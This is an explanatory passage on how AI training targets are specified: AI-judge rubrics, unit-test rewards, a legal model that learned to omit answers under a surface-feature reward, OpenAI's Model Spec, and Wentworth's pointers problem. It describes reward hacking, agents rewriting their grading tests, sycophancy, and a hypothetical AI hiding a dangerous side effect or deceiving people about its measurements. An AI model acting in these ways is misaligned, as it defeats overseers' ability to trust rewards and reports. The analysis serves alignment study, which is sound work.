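A rubric breaks the target into criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and politeness. A judge, usually another language model, applies them to each answer. This lets developers examine what they are rewarding, which is harder with scores learned from comparisons.

Wang and colleagues point out that replacing human annotators with an AI judge still leaves a gap between proxy and target. The trained model now optimises the judge's approximation of human values, and may learn to exploit the judge's blind spots.

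Judges often give agents too much credit for polish, as when an agent cheerfully confirms a booking that has failed. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a judge's rubric by testing it on agents' work with known outcomes. A language model examined the judge's mistakes and proposed revisions. The researchers kept the version that agreed best with the true outcomes, then tested it on new tasks.

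The false-pass rate on customer-service tasks was 17.3% with a generic rubric and 11.5% with the revised one. This difference came from only three cases, and overall agreement with the true outcomes did not improve significantly (p = .248). The approach is promising because it connects the rubric to something outside the judge, but the evidence is weak. The study used the rubric only to evaluate agents, and a model trained on it might find new ways to get undeserved passes from the judge.

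### Automatic checks

When a program can verify the outcome, developers don't need a judge's opinion. A coding model can earn a reward when its code passes unit tests, which run parts of the code and compare the results with the expected ones. A mathematics model can earn one when its final answer is correct. These rewards are consistent and hard to earn through flattery.

Rewards computed by a program cover only what the program checks. Suppose developers want a function that sorts any list of numbers and test it on three lists. A function that stores the three sorted lists and returns the right one will pass without being able to sort anything else. Hidden tests on new lists would catch it, but might still miss slow code, security holes or damage to other parts of the software.

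Wang and colleagues note that a reward for the final answer does not depend on how the model reached it. A guess with invented reasoning can earn as much as a valid proof. An agent that can edit files may also be able to rewrite the tests used to grade it. Developers can protect the tests and check more of the work, but each addition requires them to decide what else they want.

### A legal model that stopped answering

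*Better Call Reward*, the experiment with the legal model, shows what can happen when a reward omits something so obvious that nobody thinks to state it. The researchers deliberately rewarded only surface features: citations, legal jargon and length. The reward did not depend on whether the model answered correctly, or even on whether it answered at all.

Each of the 320 test questions required a yes or no on a final line:

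| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered in the required format | 288 | 35 |
| Correct answers | 160 | 23 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Accuracy when it answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |

Almost all of the fall in accuracy came from missing answers. *Better Call Reward* calls this strategic abstention and proves that leaving out the answer is an optimal response to the reward, as long as doing so doesn't reduce the rewarded features. A long essay with no conclusion gets the same reward as the same essay with one, and a higher reward than a short correct answer.

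The results do not establish that the model learned to avoid commitment, because the length limit may have cut off many responses before the model reached its answer, which was supposed to come last. The researchers limited each response to 256 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces. Average length rose from 136 tokens early in training to about 250 in the second half, and the reward continued to increase with length up to about 308 words, which would not fit within the limit. Running the trained model again with a higher limit would help distinguish the two explanations.

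It is also unclear whether the model kept its legal ability. The 65.7% accuracy is based on only 35 answers, and on a smaller set of questions the model got one of its five answers right. Before training, it did only slightly better than guessing, so it had little ability to lose.

In this case, the researchers could fix the reward by making it depend on whether the model gave a correct answer. Checking the format of the citations would not be enough, because a format check can't show whether a case exists. Every case name they extracted from the trained model's responses to held-out questions passed such a check.

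### Stating the target in words

Developers can also describe how they want a model to behave and train it to follow the description. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public example. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

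Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises what the values mean. Honesty, for example, includes being truthful about what the model did and what it is unsure of, and supporting human agency means helping people understand, choose and act for themselves. The updated spec also explains how the model should use conversations, memories and other context to judge what someone wants.

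The target here differs from both the user's literal instruction and their immediate approval, and OpenAI's Model Spec warns against relying on either, in passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user asks for help sending an angry email, the model may point out that the user could regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of regret as a decision the user has already made.

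This is a much better description of helpfulness than a thumbs-up. But the five values can conflict, and a description is most useful if it helps settle hard conflicts. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so neither a model nor a reader learns from them what to do in difficult cases.

A description also doesn't produce a reward by itself. In Adcock and Collier's framework, it is part of the systematised concept, and developers still have to build the instrument. They might ask annotators to choose the answer that fits the Spec better, or have an AI judge score each answer against it. These methods have the same weaknesses as other comparisons and rubrics, but developers can now check the scores against the description.

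The GPT-4o episode shows why a stated goal also needs a good test. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, but OpenAI's release process had no test for it. OpenAI later acknowledged that stating its goals was not enough without strong evaluations. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that credits Reuters, OpenAI accepts that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec and is exploring new ways to train them.

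### The pointers problem

Even a perfect description of the target refers to things as people understand them. Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that this makes it hard to say what an AI should be learning when it learns human values.

Wentworth represents a person as an agent who chooses actions to maximise expected utility, E[u(X)], where X is the set of variables in the person's model of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. Most of these variables are latent. People care about the actual values of these variables, not their own estimates. For example, someone can want a missing friend to be happy even if they will never find out whether the friend is.

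An annotator can report only an estimate based on what they have seen. In Wentworth's main example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide that the pictures don't show, so the person ranks it as highly as a similar world without one. If the person ranks worlds low when mass graves appear in the news, the AI may learn to prefer genocides that nobody reports.

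Suppose a peaceful world is worth 10, one with a hidden genocide is worth 0, and one with a minor injustice on the front page is worth 8. A person who thinks there is a 1% chance that a peaceful-looking world conceals a genocide will rate any such world 9.9, including the one that does conceal a genocide. An AI that maximises this person's ratings will choose the hidden genocide over the visible injustice.

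The person could rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures of their results. But people can't foresee everything a complicated action will do, and they may have no concepts for some of it. Watching what people choose is also limited, because many people care about strangers whom their choices will never affect, and those choices can't show how much they care.

Wentworth points out that the target may not only be hidden but also have no counterpart in the AI's model of the world. Suppose someone values the happiness of ghosts. If the AI adopts that person's model, it will make bad predictions because ghosts don't exist, but if it uses a better model, nothing in that model will correspond to the target. Wentworth uses the term "pointers problem" for the general task of finding what, if anything, a person's latent variables refer to in the world or in another model.

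Ghosts are an extreme case, but the same problem can arise with ordinary psychological concepts. Abram Demski, another researcher in AI alignment, uses the example of depression. Suppose people think of depression as a single hidden condition, while an AI, like some psychologists, models it as a system of symptoms that affect one another. People want less depression, but the AI's model has no variable for it, so someone has to decide which changes to the symptoms count as an improvement.

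### Would a capable AI know what we mean?

Some readers of Wentworth's post replied that this will be a minor problem, because a capable AI will understand human concepts well enough that we could tell it what we want in English. If someone at dinner asks for the butter, a language model can work out that they mean the butter on the table, without a mathematical account of what "butter" refers to.

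Wentworth answered that an AI may know what we mean without having been trained to pursue it. Suppose developers train an AI to maximise how often someone presses a button, and that person promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion generator. The AI may understand exactly what sort of generator the person wants and still supply a design with a dangerous side effect, as long as the person is unlikely to notice it before pressing the button.

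The critics could accept this and call it a separate problem of motivation. On their view, finding the AI's concept of a safe generator is one task, and making the AI pursue that concept is another, which has nothing to do with ghosts. Wentworth thinks the first task includes specifying the concept well enough to use in training. Developers need to know how to identify and reward the right concept, even if it already exists somewhere inside the AI.

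Language models usually understand ordinary requests, so developers probably don't need to define everyday concepts from scratch. This supports part of the critics' case. But the GPT-4o episode supports Wentworth's reply, because OpenAI accidentally rewarded flattery even though the model could almost certainly have explained what flattery is. Understanding is also hard to verify in unfamiliar cases, because an AI could predict what people will say about a concept without applying the concept as they would on reflection.

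### Demski's and Kosoy's proposals

Demski suggests that an AI should pursue people's values using models that people believe track the things they care about. For example, the AI should use its estimate of depression only if people expect that estimate to correlate with actual depression. Agreement with people's own estimates is not the test, because an AI could achieve it by deceiving them.

People can meet this condition without understanding the AI's model. Demski compares the AI to a psychiatrist whose outstanding research on depression includes a theory that has led to better treatments. A patient might trust this psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed they are more than their own. If the patient's concept of depression doesn't translate well into the psychiatrist's, the patient's standards for what makes a theory better should determine what to do.

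This avoids giving the AI a flawed human model, but it depends on people judging well whom to trust. An AI that can't cure depression might still persuade people that it measures depression well. Demski sensibly requires people to consider whether the AI is trying to fool them, but doesn't give them a reliable way to find out. Wentworth is more hopeful about finding direct correspondences between models. A concept such as "tree" picks out a pattern that helps predict many things, so an AI with a very different view of the world would probably recognise the same pattern.

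Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, starts from the fact that people learn. A person considers many hypotheses about the world and changes their mind about which is right. Their values have to apply under every hypothesis to make sense throughout this process.

Kosoy's formal proposal begins with a basic ontology, a loose description of the kinds of things that exist and how they can change. The person's reward function, r, applies to states in this ontology. Each more detailed hypothesis comes with a map, ι, from its own states to states in the basic ontology. The reward for a detailed state s is then

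r(ι(s)).

For example, the basic ontology might include people who can be happy or unhappy. One hypothesis could describe people in terms of cells and another in terms of atoms. Each would need a rule for which arrangements count as a happy person. Someone could then change their mind about physics and still care about happiness.

Kosoy wants the AI to use the person's initial beliefs as well as their reward function, so that relying on the AI is rational from the person's point of view. Kosoy argues that the AI can still be wiser than the person, even though it starts with the same beliefs, because it can observe and do different things. For example, it can run programs on a computer, which in effect lets it consider more hypotheses than the person can.

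Kosoy explains how someone can coherently value a latent variable before knowing the correct theory of the world, but not how to discover a real person's basic ontology, which the proposal treats as fixed. If that ontology includes ghosts, every hypothesis needs a rule for identifying them. Kosoy also leaves open what an AI can be sure to learn when two hypotheses predict the same observations but different rewards. For instance, one hypothesis might imply that a silent patient is content and the other that the patient is suffering. If no observation could distinguish them, the AI's decision will depend on how likely it considered each hypothesis at the start.
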